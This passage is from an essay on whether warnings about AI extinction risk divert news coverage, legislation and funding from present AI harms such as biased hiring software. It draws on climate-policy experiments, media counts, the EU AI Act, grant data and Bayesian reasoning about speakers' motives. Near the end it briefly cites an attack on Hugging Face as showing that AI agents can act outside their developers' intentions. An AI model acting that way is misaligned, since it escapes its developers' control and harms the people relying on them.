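The pandemic study had no control group, because nobody in Britain avoided the pandemic. The 14 months between the surveys also included school climate strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires, which may have offset any fall in concern caused by the virus. Evensen and colleagues thought this unlikely, because very few people had taken part in the protests and hearing about such events didn't predict a change in views. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the overall evidence mixed and cites studies in which worry about climate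 change fell during the pandemic or armed conflicts.

Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry since 2008, because beliefs tend to settle as a subject becomes familiar. If they are right, the reassuring result from 2020 may not apply to AI. Most people had thought about deepfakes or biased hiring software for only a few years when Hoes and Gilardi questioned them, so concern about these harms may be easier to dislodge than concern about climate change now is. The Zurich ratings show little sign of this after five headlines, but they don't measure the effect of a recession or a war.

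### The nudge and the carbon tax

Some experiments do find clear displacement. In 2019 three researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six experiments testing whether a cheap policy reduces support for a more effective but more expensive one. The expensive policy was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon, and the cheap one was a nudge, a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding any. Electricity companies would enroll customers in a green energy plan by default, and customers could opt out.

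In the first experiment, 201 people imagined that they were policymakers. Half of them could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70% adopted it. The other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and 55% adopted the tax, either alone or with the nudge. The second experiment found drops of about eight percentage points, which could have been due to chance, but later experiments found larger effects.

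The researchers then checked whether people disliked passing two policies at once. For some participants, they replaced the green energy nudge with one on retirement savings. The green energy nudge reduced support for the tax from 45% to 26%, while the retirement nudge left it at about 44%. So support fell only when the second policy was aimed at the same problem as the tax.

The researchers suspected that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem without paying much for it. To test this, they told some participants how little the nudge would achieve before asking about the tax. Support for the tax was 72% in this group, 60% among those who saw the nudge first without this information, and 70% among those who saw the tax first. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes worked about as well. Support for the nudge did not fall in either case.

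The effect also appeared among people with policy experience. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked in jobs that influenced policy, 76% supported the tax when they considered it first and 59% when they considered the nudge first. The decisions were still imaginary, and a real legislature has staff, lobbyists and party leaders who might notice that the nudge was too weak. But these decisions were closer to those officials make than anything in the Zurich experiments.

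### Why a remedy displaces more than a worry

Hoes and Gilardi let people worry about everything. Having to choose explains why extinction came last in the message test, but it can't explain why the carbon-tax result differed from theirs, because people in the carbon-tax research could have adopted both policies and many declined to.

A better explanation is that a second danger doesn't make the first look solved. Reading that AI might escape human control gives people no reason to conclude that hiring software has stopped discriminating, whereas learning of an easy way to cut carbon emissions does give them a reason, though a poor one, to think a painful tax is unnecessary. This explanation also fits the finding that the effect disappeared when people learned how little the nudge would do.

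If this is right, critics of extinction talk should worry less about the warnings than about the easy remedies that companies or governments offer in response. Ryan Calo suspected that a promise to reduce extinction risk would amount to vague white papers and workshops. A voluntary safety pledge might work like the green energy nudge, giving people the impression that somebody is dealing with AI and that a law on discrimination can wait.

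Researchers could test this by adapting the carbon-tax design. They would ask some people whether to require independent audits of hiring software, and ask others the same question alongside a voluntary pledge by AI companies to prevent catastrophes. Support for audits should fall if people see "AI risk" as one problem that the pledge helps to solve. It should stay the same if they see discrimination and extinction as separate problems, as the climate participants evidently saw carbon and pensions.

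Hoes and Gilardi have some evidence that people see AI catastrophes and present harms as separate problems. When they analysed which ratings tended to rise and fall together, catastrophes formed one cluster and present harms another. But people who can tell two dangers apart may still assume that a programme with "AI safety" in its name covers both. If they do, telling participants that the pledge would do nothing about hiring software should restore support for the audits, much as telling people how little the nudge would achieve restored support for the tax.

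## Did news coverage, law-making or funding move away from present harms?

Survey answers can stay the same while editors, legislators and foundations change what they do. In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, noticed that people on both sides of the debate were making confident claims about attention and money without looking at any data. So he looked at search traffic, Twitter followers, grants and new policies, and compared AI with environmentalism. He thought each kind of evidence was weak by itself, but that together they gave some reason to believe extinction talk had not so far taken attention or resources away from present harms. He disclosed that his own work was closer to the safety side than the ethics side.

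Most of the evidence since then is trends, which show that something changed but not why. Some is correlation, meaning two things moved together. Grunewald's analysis of searches seems to be the only attempt at a causal estimate for news, laws or funding.

### What people searched for

Grunewald took Google search data from January 2022 onwards and asked whether interest in present harms, and in the people and organisations working on them, changed when interest in extinction risk rose. ChatGPT could have raised both, so he adjusted for general interest in AI. Written as equations, his model looks roughly like this:

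harm = a × extinction + b × AI + other causes

extinction = c × AI + other causes

Each word stands for search interest in that subject, and *a* is the effect he wanted to estimate. The method works only if the "other causes" in the first line are unrelated to those in the second.

He measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much a topic's search interest usually varies. A rise of 0.3 would take a topic from its median level to about its 62nd percentile, which he considered a fairly weak effect. The table gives six of his 14 results. The last column compares the months after extinction risk became big news in spring 2023 with the months before that, back to ChatGPT's release.

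| Search topic | Estimated effect of extinction interest | 95% interval | Change after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Timnit Gebru | +0.2 | −0.04 to +0.37 | +0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

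For ten of the 14 topics, the interval included zero. Search interest clearly fell for two subjects, copyright and AI ethics, and clearly rose for two critics, Bender and the organisation that Joy Buolamwini founded. Four results are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they suggest that extinction talk could make its critics better known without making people more curious about the harms they work on. The copyright result means little, as Grunewald pointed out, because most people who search for copyright aren't thinking about AI.

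Searches for copyright rose greatly in 2023, even though extinction talk has a negative effect on them in the model. If the model is right, something else caused the increase. Interest rose for 11 of the 14 topics, but that trend alone does not show why.

The model has two problems that could bias its results in opposite directions. A Senate hearing on AI might lead people to look up both extinction and deepfakes. The "other causes" would then be related, and extinction talk would look more helpful than it was. But the model also adjusts for general interest in AI, so it leaves out people who became interested in AI because of extinction talk and then read about bias. This could make extinction talk look less helpful than it was.

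Grunewald checked the model by testing whether interest in extinction risk also raised searches for people who warn about it. It mostly did, but the estimated effect for Eliezer Yudkowsky was 0.1, a quarter of the effect for Bender, who thinks such warnings are nonsense. That is hard to believe, and Grunewald said the model was not accurate. It is safer to read his coefficients as correlations, although they have the form of causal estimates.

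Trends in Twitter follower counts support the same conclusion. Prominent critics gained followers at least as fast during and after the alarm of spring 2023 as before it, and Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan had sudden jumps. People often follow a critic because they enjoy the quarrel, so the jumps don't show that anyone read more about faulty welfare algorithms. But they make it hard to argue that extinction talk drowned these critics out, at least online.

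The comparison with environmentalism was the least useful of the five. Few people complain that climate change distracts from overfishing or the decline of birds, which others had taken as a sign that such worries don't compete. Grunewald thought the complaint was rare because hardly any environmentalists care only about immediate harms.

### What newspapers printed

Extinction makes up a small part of the news about AI's dangers, according to the largest count so far. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to find articles that reported a negative effect of AI and to sort the effects into categories. An article could fall into several categories.

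| Category | Share of 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (child abuse material, toxic speech) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. Environmental damage got about a quarter as much coverage as existential risk. Campaigners against data centres therefore had more reason to feel ignored than campaigners against biased software, but these figures don't show that extinction stories reduced coverage of either issue.

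The percentages pool 34 months, so we can't tell from them whether coverage of present harms grew more slowly after May 2023. But they give a rough idea of how much displacement was possible. About 1,180 articles in the sample reported an existential risk, and about 8,250 reported a societal one. If every existential-risk article had replaced a societal-risk article, there would have been about 14% more societal-risk articles without extinction talk. The true loss would almost certainly be smaller, since many of these articles may have taken no space from other AI stories. However, counting articles ignores prominence, and one front-page story may matter more than ten short items on inside pages.

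In a test against human coders, GPT-4o put about 15% of the effects into a plainly wrong category. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, and newspapers that charge readers may cover AI differently from free ones.

Coverage varied somewhat with outlets' politics. Right-leaning outlets reported existential risks in 9.1% of their articles and environmental risks in 0.7%, compared with 6.8% and 2.4% for left-leaning outlets. This correlation could reflect what editors believe, what readers want or which countries the outlets come from. European outlets gave existential risk more coverage (9.0%) than the global average, yet Europe also passed the most detailed law on present harms.

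*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) tracked which AI risks opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers discussed over time, up to October 2023. Three of the researchers read the 74 pieces that were really about AI and sorted them by the kind of risk at the core of the argument. Thirty-one were about short-term risks, 11 about long-term or existential ones, and 32 about neither. After ChatGPT came out, both kinds of warning became more frequent, but the short-term kind increased much more.

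Sweden is a good place to look for displacement because Max Tegmark is Swedish and often appears in the country's media. But the sample is small enough that a few people could change the result. One mathematician wrote all four of the mathematicians' pieces about long-term risk, and no computer scientist or politician in the sample wrote about it. The finding is a trend, with no comparison to what the Swedish media would have published if nobody had talked about extinction.

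One exchange in the Swedish data shows how extinction talk can bring present harms into print. On 18 February 2023 *Göteborgs-Posten* published a piece accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it published another, whose title translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, who also worked on the study, co-wrote the second piece, and her colleagues classified it. If it was a reply to the first, as the timing suggests, then a warning about extinction prompted a critic to write about other problems. People who make the distraction charge in a newspaper usually draw some attention to present harms too.

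Other counts are harder to interpret. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the language of warning made up a much larger share of AI coverage after ChatGPT's release. Unexplained references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" also became more common. A researcher can't classify such a reference as being about present harms or extinction, and a reader who worries about fraud may understand it quite differently from one who has just seen a *Terminator* film.

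The OECD says the incidents in its monitor seem to be getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". AI news also includes product launches, share prices and data-centre deals, all of which have multiplied. Extinction stories may account for part of the fall in share, but coverage of a stock market boom could have caused it alone.

Coverage of some harms has declined relative to others. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some gain in share, some come and go and some decline. Time reported in January 2026 that entries on discrimination and misinformation in the AI Incident Database fell in 2025, while those on malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. Malicious use is mostly a present harm, so subjects such as scams probably competed for reporters' time more than extinction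 did, though a critic could see the fall in discrimination reports as a delayed effect of talk about extinction. The classifications also came from an AI tool that had not been fully validated.

News stories about AI causing human extinction have become more common. A University of Nottingham blogger who searched a news database in June 2023 found over 2,000 articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* reports that in 2023, for the first time, more newspaper articles about the apocalypse touched on AI than on nuclear concerns. Disease had surged in such articles during the pandemic, and climate had been the leading topic in the 2010s. If newspapers have limited space for apocalyptic stories, AI may have displaced some coverage of other apocalyptic threats.

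*Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed three high-profile US dailies that politicians read and found a cautious tone, with more emphasis on everyday uses and current impacts than on speculative futures. Coverage was more positive when only developers or vendors talked about their own AI tools. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a company hoping to keep present harms out of a story might do better with good news than with frightening news.

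### The surge of September 2026

All of these counts end before the biggest wave of extinction coverage so far. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon's resignation message drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI under control, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a Los Angeles Times columnist complained that almost every news website and cable show had taken up the story. He thought that warnings like Coxon's distract from real harms such as job losses and environmental damage from data centres, but he gave no figures to show that coverage of those harms had fallen.

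The surge could serve as a natural experiment, in which events approximate random assignment by a researcher. It has advantages over May 2023. ChatGPT was nearly four years old, so its release can't explain a sudden change. Coverage also jumped within days because one man resigned, and newspapers had no part in choosing the date.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether other AI coverage changed in those weeks. A researcher could do this without much difficulty by counting articles about harms that have little to do with losing control of AI, such as biased hiring software or deepfake scams, before and after Coxon's message, in outlets that covered it heavily and outlets that didn't. The OECD's monitor lists nearly 19,000 incidents and hazards and was still adding everyday ones in November, including a report of AI-generated influencers in shopping scams.

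Other events would complicate the result. OpenAI's September pause was also in the news, and candidates in the midterm campaigns were arguing about jobs and electricity. Axios pointed out that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. The election would probably have increased coverage of those complaints whatever Coxon did, and could hide a drop in coverage that his message caused. Biased software would be a better subject to track, since few candidates were campaigning on it.

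### What happened to Europe's AI Act

Kayser-Bril argues that extinction talk helped the companies weaken European rules on present harms, relying on the order of Ursula von der Leyen's statements and decisions. His argument can be checked against the legislative record, which shows what negotiators did to the Act's rules on present harms while alarm about extinction was at its height.

EU lawmakers expanded the AI Act's protections against present harms while they negotiated it. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 banned four kinds of AI practice, such as social scoring by public authorities. The European Parliament voted for a longer list on 14 June 2023, two weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction. The law agreed that December bans eight. The additions include software that reads employees' emotions and databases of faces scraped from the internet. The law also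 kept strict duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and lending, and added duties for the most powerful general models.

Negotiators also weakened some of the protections by giving police forces exceptions to the limits on face recognition and letting companies exempt some systems that perform only minor tasks. Neither change had an obvious connection to extinction. The most public fight of those months was over general models, the part of the law closest to the extinction debate. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for these models instead of binding rules, because they feared that European developers would fall behind. So the governments that tried hardest to soften the Act in late 2023 were resisting the demands of people worried about catastrophe.

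Kayser-Bril's case looks better after 2023. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the Act's high-risk duties, most of which had been due in August 2026, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Someone rejected by biased hiring software next year will therefore have less protection than under the original timetable. The package also bans AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, so legislators had not lost interest in present harms altogether.

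Officials justified the delay by saying that technical standards weren't ready and that European companies needed lighter and cheaper rules. The second argument had gained force in 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a report for the Commission that regulation was holding back European competitiveness. Fear of falling behind America and China is enough to explain the delay, even if the official reasons weren't the real ones, and people with that fear usually want less regulation of every kind.

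One detail fits the distraction charge. The duties on general models, including those meant to prevent catastrophes, began to apply in August 2025, and the Omnibus left them largely unchanged. Bareis and colleagues note that Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people warning of extinction, chaired a working group on the code of practice for these models. A critic may reasonably resent that Europe has rules in force against a disaster that may never happen while its rules for hiring software are delayed. But the original timetable had already put general models first, and companies could follow a code of practice without waiting for the unfinished technical standards. The different treatment does not show that warnings of extinction caused the delay, and these administrative reasons explain it fairly well.

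### Bletchley, Washington and Sacramento

The UK's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is the clearest case of extinction talk taking up much of an agenda. Three of the four roundtables on risk were on subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. Grunewald counted this as evidence against his own conclusion. The organisers had said beforehand that they didn't mean to minimise bias, misinformation or automation, but thought other international processes and national governments could deal with those better.

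The emphasis didn't last. The AI Action Summit in France in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in India a year later both had much broader agendas. If Bletchley displaced present harms from summits, it did so for little more than a year. Displacement within a single meeting is also almost certain, because the hours are fixed, so it is weak evidence of displacement elsewhere.

President Biden's executive order on AI came out in the same week as the Bletchley summit and addressed both sets of problems. It required the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and told agencies to deal with discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Grunewald found that critics mostly thought the order would be hard to enforce or paid too little attention to data, and he saw nobody objecting that it neglected current harms.

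President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, ending both its reporting rules for large models and its sections on discrimination. If extinction talk had been pushing present harms aside in Washington, the reporting rules should have outlasted the sections on discrimination. Combining the two agendas in one order had given them the same opponents. The order that replaced it three days later promised American dominance in AI and systems free from "ideological bias".

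Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, elections, privacy and workers' rights between June and November 2023. Introducing a bill takes little effort, so this is weak evidence. But in May 2025 Congress passed a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. It had passed no comparable law on catastrophic risk by then.

California has acted on both catastrophic risk and present harms. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder law on catastrophic risk, and a law on companion chatbots, but vetoed a bill that would have restricted automated firing. He said he vetoed the firing bill because it was too broad, though the 2025 decisions alone could suggest that concern about catastrophe had displaced concern for workers. The state's 2026 laws then covered the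 auditing of AI systems and the firing of workers by AI alone, so the subject returned after the earlier bill failed. This is the record of one state, with no similar state for comparison.

### Grants and budgets

Ford and MacArthur are two large American foundations that fund work on present harms. Grunewald examined whether the organisations they support had found it harder to raise money after extinction became a popular worry. The foundations' grants ran for different periods, so the table shows the average amount per year for each grant.

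| Funder | Recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Algorithmic Justice League | $0.11 million | $0.44 million |
| Ford | Distributed AI Research Institute | $0.33 million | $0.55 million |
| MacArthur | AI for the People | $0.10 million | $0.18 million |

News coverage, law-making and funding concerned with present harms all increased. Ford made its two 2023 grants in August, after the spring alarm, but MacArthur may have decided on its grant before the alarm. In 2021, MacArthur had also given $1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, and Grunewald's list shows no renewal. He warned that foundations can take months to decide on a grant and longer to change their priorities, so the figures could rule out only a quick collapse in funding.

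Three grants are too few to establish a trend, but larger sums followed. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to efforts focused on present harms. In October 2025, a coalition of ten, again including Ford and MacArthur, committed $500 million over five years to making AI serve people and communities. The foundations may have spent some of that money anyway under another name. Even so, those that cared about present harms before the alarm about extinction seem to still care about them and to have bigger budgets for addressing them.

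Work on extinction risk has probably received more philanthropic money overall, since Open Philanthropy's grants alone had reached $336 million by 2023. Spread evenly, the $500 million comes to $100 million a year for issues ranging from elections to the arts. But none of these figures is evidence that a donor moved money from one kind of work to the other.

Government spending is a better test, because governments could fund work on either extreme risks or present harms. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind systems like ChatGPT. Two months later its research funding agency announced £31 million for Responsible AI UK, a programme that works on fairness, trust and everyday uses. The taskforce soon turned to extreme risks and became the AI Safety Institute. But the government had originally promised the taskforce's money for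 building British capability and helping people adopt safe AI, so if alarm about extinction diverted the money, it was mainly from industrial policy.

The clearest cut to research on present harms came in April 2025, when the US National Science Foundation said it would end grants that no longer matched its priorities. It named misinformation and diversity among the affected subjects, which put research on biased algorithms at risk on both counts. The administration objected to this work on political grounds and was no friendlier to people who warn of extinction. Funding for fairness research fell in 2025 while talk of extinction remained prominent, but that talk did not cause the fall.

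### The visibility gap

The more careful version of the charge concerns new institutions and the harms their founders designed them to detect. In 2024 Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, several of them at the Alan Turing Institute in London, argued that there was a "visibility gap" between the harms AI was already causing and the speculative risks that occupied governments. Researchers had extensively documented discrimination, toxic output, copyright violations and the exploitation of workers and natural resources. Yet the Bletchley summit and a similar process among the G7 countries concentrated on technical safety and catastrophe.

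They responded with a catalogue of 14 kinds of harm, grouped by whether they affect individuals, society or the living world. Such a list is meant to change what officials check. An official who works from a taxonomy of dangerous capabilities will test whether a model can help make a weapon, but may never ask who labelled the training data or how much water the data centre used, which in Proctor's terms is selective attention.

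The distraction argument can be true even if newspapers cover present harms well. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that academic papers on risk often concentrate on technical failures and limitations alongside social effects, while news reports give more weight to tangible consequences for society. Misinformation, for instance, ranked only seventh among the risks in the academic papers but played a larger role in the news. Officials who take their list of dangers from specialists may therefore hear less about the risks that worry everyone else.

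Institutions also last longer than news coverage. The British institute is a good example of what Bareis and colleagues call "political lock-in effects". In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. By then the summits had moved on to other themes, but the institute kept its staff, budget and narrower subject.

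Domínguez Hernández and colleagues compare what researchers had documented with what governments discussed, and their comparison shows a correlation between the new institutions and the neglect of present harms. It doesn't show that the same governments would have set up an institute for algorithmic discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction. Britain might have had no institute at all. Its data protection and equality regulators already have duties covering some of the harms on the list, and the organisers of Bletchley were relying on bodies like these to deal with present harms. How much the gap matters depends on whether such bodies do so. In the European Union, present harms were supposed to be dealt with under the AI Act's high-risk rules, which now start in December 2027 at the earliest.

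## Does a speaker's interest tell us whether the extinction risk is real?

Kayser-Bril, Tegmark and Sacks each ask readers to distrust someone because of what that person stands to gain. Even if one of them is right about the motives, we would still have to ask whether AI might kill everyone, how far to believe a particular person who says so or denies it, and how much attention the subject deserves. These questions can have different answers, so someone could consistently think that Sam Altman is an unreliable witness, that the risk is real anyway, and that newspapers give it too much space.

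### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. It would be a fallacy to conclude that AI won't kill anyone because executives profit from talk of extinction, or that AI must be dangerous because companies profit from calm. Clarence Little was wrong about cigarettes because of what smoke does to lungs, not because of who paid him. If the tobacco companies had paid him to say that asbestos causes cancer, he would have been right. The politicised sceptics Seth Baum describes could likewise be right about superintelligence.

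People also make the mistake of believing a claim because the speaker seems sincere. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, which is a good reason to think he means what he says but a much weaker reason to think he is right, because sincere people are often wrong.

Matthew Adelstein accused David Sacks of something like the genetic fallacy. He told Roytburg that the fact that some wealthy people agree the risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". He added that even AI developers see a few per cent chance of extinction. But that argument also relies on who is speaking, so it needs the same care.

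Accusations about money can also be unfair. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, Siegel, a researcher who had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities, describes criticising anti-smoking groups for inaccurate claims about second-hand smoke. By his account, people then accused him of taking tobacco money, and he was expelled from a tobacco policy mailing list. His funding couldn't settle whether the groups had exaggerated the effect of second-hand smoke on heart disease.

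Still, most people can't evaluate the arguments about extinction themselves, so they have to decide whom to trust, and it helps to know who funds a speaker. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, give the example of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. 90% of the government-funded studies of low doses found a link with harm, and none of the industry-funded ones did. Some of the industry studies had used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A resembles. A reader who knew only who had funded the studies would have had good reason to be suspicious, and would have found this fault by checking the methods.

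### What a warning is worth

Bayes' rule shows more exactly how much a warning should change your mind. You start with a prior, the probability you gave the risk before you heard the warning. Then you ask how likely the speaker would be to give this warning if the risk were real, and how likely if it weren't.

odds after = odds before × (chance of the warning if the risk is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

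Suppose you start out thinking there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that the risk is real, meaning that AI will kill everyone unless somebody prevents it. An executive warns of extinction because it attracts investors, and he would do so whether or not the risk was real. His warning is equally likely either way, so your estimate should stay at 5%. Now suppose the warning comes from a researcher who would be three times as likely to give it if the risk were real as if it weren't. The odds become 3 to 19, a probability of 3 in 22, or about 14%.

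The executive's warning is worthless as evidence for or against the risk. Someone who lowers their probability that the risk is real from 5% to 1% on learning that the person warning about it has an interest in doing so has made a mistake. The warning would count against the risk only if the executive were more likely to give it when the risk wasn't real. Perhaps an executive who knew his product was deadly would keep quiet, as the cigarette makers did, and only one who thought it safe would boast about the danger. If the warning were half as likely when the risk was real as when it wasn't, 5% would fall to about 2.6%. But a critic who argues this way would need some evidence of how executives behave when they are frightened of their own product.

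Denials work the same way. If Nick Clegg would have called the fears a "moral panic" however well founded they were, his remark should leave your estimate at 5%. It doesn't show that AI is safe or that Meta is hiding something. A denial that is three times as likely if the risk isn't real as if it is, perhaps from an expert with nothing at stake, should lower your estimate to about 1.7%.

Usually we don't know which kind of speaker we are listening to. Suppose an executive is equally likely to be a salesman, who would always warn, or an honest expert, who would warn 60% of the time if the risk were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. Averaging the two gives an 80% chance of a warning if the risk is real and 60% if it isn't. The warning then raises a 5% estimate of the risk to about 6.6%. If you became surer that he was a salesman, the estimate would fall back towards 5%, but not below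 it.

Sincerity isn't enough either. Someone who would be frightened whatever the facts, because of temperament or because all his friends are frightened, tells us no more than the salesman does. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is good evidence that he believed his own warning. How much it should persuade anyone else depends on whether he saw something there that would have looked different if the danger were imaginary.

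The speakers' independence also matters. Two researchers who reached the warning separately, each as reliable as the one above, would raise your estimate from 5% to about 32%. If the second is only repeating the first, your estimate should stay at 14%. The hundreds of signatures on the 2023 statement are therefore weaker evidence than hundreds of separate judgements would be, though nobody knows how much weaker. Agreement among critics is also weaker evidence when they are quoting one another.

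A funder can make honest testimony uninformative by choosing whose testimony we hear. Imagine 100 experts, of whom 30 would warn if the risk were real and 10 would warn if it weren't. A donor pays to publicise ten who warn. The public hears ten sincere warnings whether or not the risk is real, so it learns nothing from them. Hill & Knowlton did much the same with doubt when its staff drew up a list of sceptical scientists. If Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of donors gives any reason to discount the alarm, this kind of selection is probably the best one. A sceptic could look instead at surveys of experts whom no donor or company had picked.

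### When may we discount dissent?

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether we can identify bad dissent, which challenges a widely held conclusion in a way that holds back knowledge. Most dissent is useful because it exposes weak assumptions. Biddle and Leuschner looked for a way to recognise the exceptions. They started with an offer by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, to pay $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the UN climate panel's fourth report.

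The offer looks improper, but it's surprisingly hard to say why. Scientists often set out to get a particular result, as the offer asked them to. The motive behind it was political or economic, but researchers who want money or fame can still do good work, and their ambition may spread them across more lines of research. Biddle and Leuschner accept that people who care only about politics or money are likely to skew their results. But some climate sceptics believe what they say, and it is very difficult to show that a scientist has no motive besides politics or money.

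So Biddle and Leuschner look at the cost of mistakes instead. They borrow an example from the philosopher Richard Rudner, who said we need to be much surer that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Companies and the public also fear different mistakes. If regulators wrongly decide that a chemical is harmful, its maker loses money (a producer risk). If they wrongly decide that it is safe, other people get ill (a public risk). On this account, dissent from a hypothesis is harmful if all four of these conditions hold:

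1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
3. It avoids producer risks at the expense of public risks.
4. Those risks fall largely on different people.

Their main example is an attack on the "hockey stick", a graph comparing the recent rise in temperatures with several centuries of earlier temperatures. Two critics, neither a climate scientist, had treated a real pattern in the data as noise and discarded it. Climate scientists soon found the error, but a congressman still used the dispute to demand funding records and computer code from Michael Mann, one of the graph's makers. Mann lost research time and had to get legal advice.

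Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object that any such test will also catch critics whom science needs. *Scientific dissent and public policy* (de Melo-Martín and Intemann, 2012) asked whether targeting dissent was a reasonable way to protect policy, and they later wrote a book on the subject. A rule against dissenters with a financial stake, for instance, would count equally against defenders of mainstream science who have one. Furman's review of the book, *The Fight against Doubt*, mentions Paul Offit, who defends vaccines and has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the UN climate panel who had investments in alternative energy.

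Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* sets out objections to the four conditions themselves. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS are a clear case of harmful dissent, but they threaten drug companies' profits, so they don't meet the third condition. The two sides also often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard, because one side dismisses as noise what the other treats as evidence. Biddle and Leuschner never claimed that their conditions would catch every case, but a test that misses AIDS denial isn't much help to an official deciding which dissenters to ignore.

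De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather focus on trust. Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president, suspected mainstream AIDS researchers of racism and turned to marginal scientists, and according to Furman about 330,000 people died unnecessarily. If he had trusted the mainstream, the dissenters would hardly have mattered. *On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent* (2016) takes a position between the two. It argues that the core problem is skewed research combined with effective publicity, and that a political or financial agenda is neither necessary nor sufficient. This seems a better guide than motive, because other researchers can check whether research is skewed without guessing at anyone's intentions.

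### No settled finding to dissent from

The table applies Biddle and Leuschner's conditions to a company that plays down the risk of extinction and to warnings of extinction that critics say distract from present harms.

| Condition | Company denies that AI might cause extinction | Warning makes present harms look minor |
|---|---|---|
| Severe consequences if wrong | Yes, the worst possible | Yes, for people whom biased or faulty systems hurt |
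| Breaks scientific standards | Unclear, because no agreed standard exists for estimating this risk | Usually not, because the warnings seldom dispute research on present harms |
| Protects producers at the public's expense | Plausibly, if it prevents safety rules | Only if it weakens rules on existing products |
| Risks fall on different people | Partly, though executives would die too | Largely, because the people harmed seldom own AI companies |

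Neither column clearly meets the second condition. On the company's side, there is no agreed way to estimate the chance of extinction, so a chief executive who dismisses it in an interview may be careless without breaking any scientific rule. The warnings would divert attention rather than create doubt, and the criteria cover only doubt.

By the time cigarette makers were denying that smoking was harmful, population studies, animal experiments and clinical work all indicated that it was. Miller gives three signs that a consensus rests on knowledge: researchers share basic assumptions and mean the same things by their terms, their evidence comes from several methods, and the people who agree are a varied group. The case for AI extinction risk does poorly on the first two. Swoboda and colleagues found writers on both sides using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Much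 of the case is also a chain of arguments. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, begins her outline of it with the claim that any given superhuman system would probably be "goal-directed", then lists holes she sees in the case. The attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can act outside their developer's intentions, but not that such a system could or would kill everyone.

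The people who take the risk seriously are a fairly varied group, but they haven't convinced the rest of the field. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks the fear is badly mistaken. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. The field has no consensus either that the risk is real or that AI is safe. Calling LeCun a denier therefore wrongly implies that the science is settled, as does Weiss-Blatt's charge of "false balance" from the other side.

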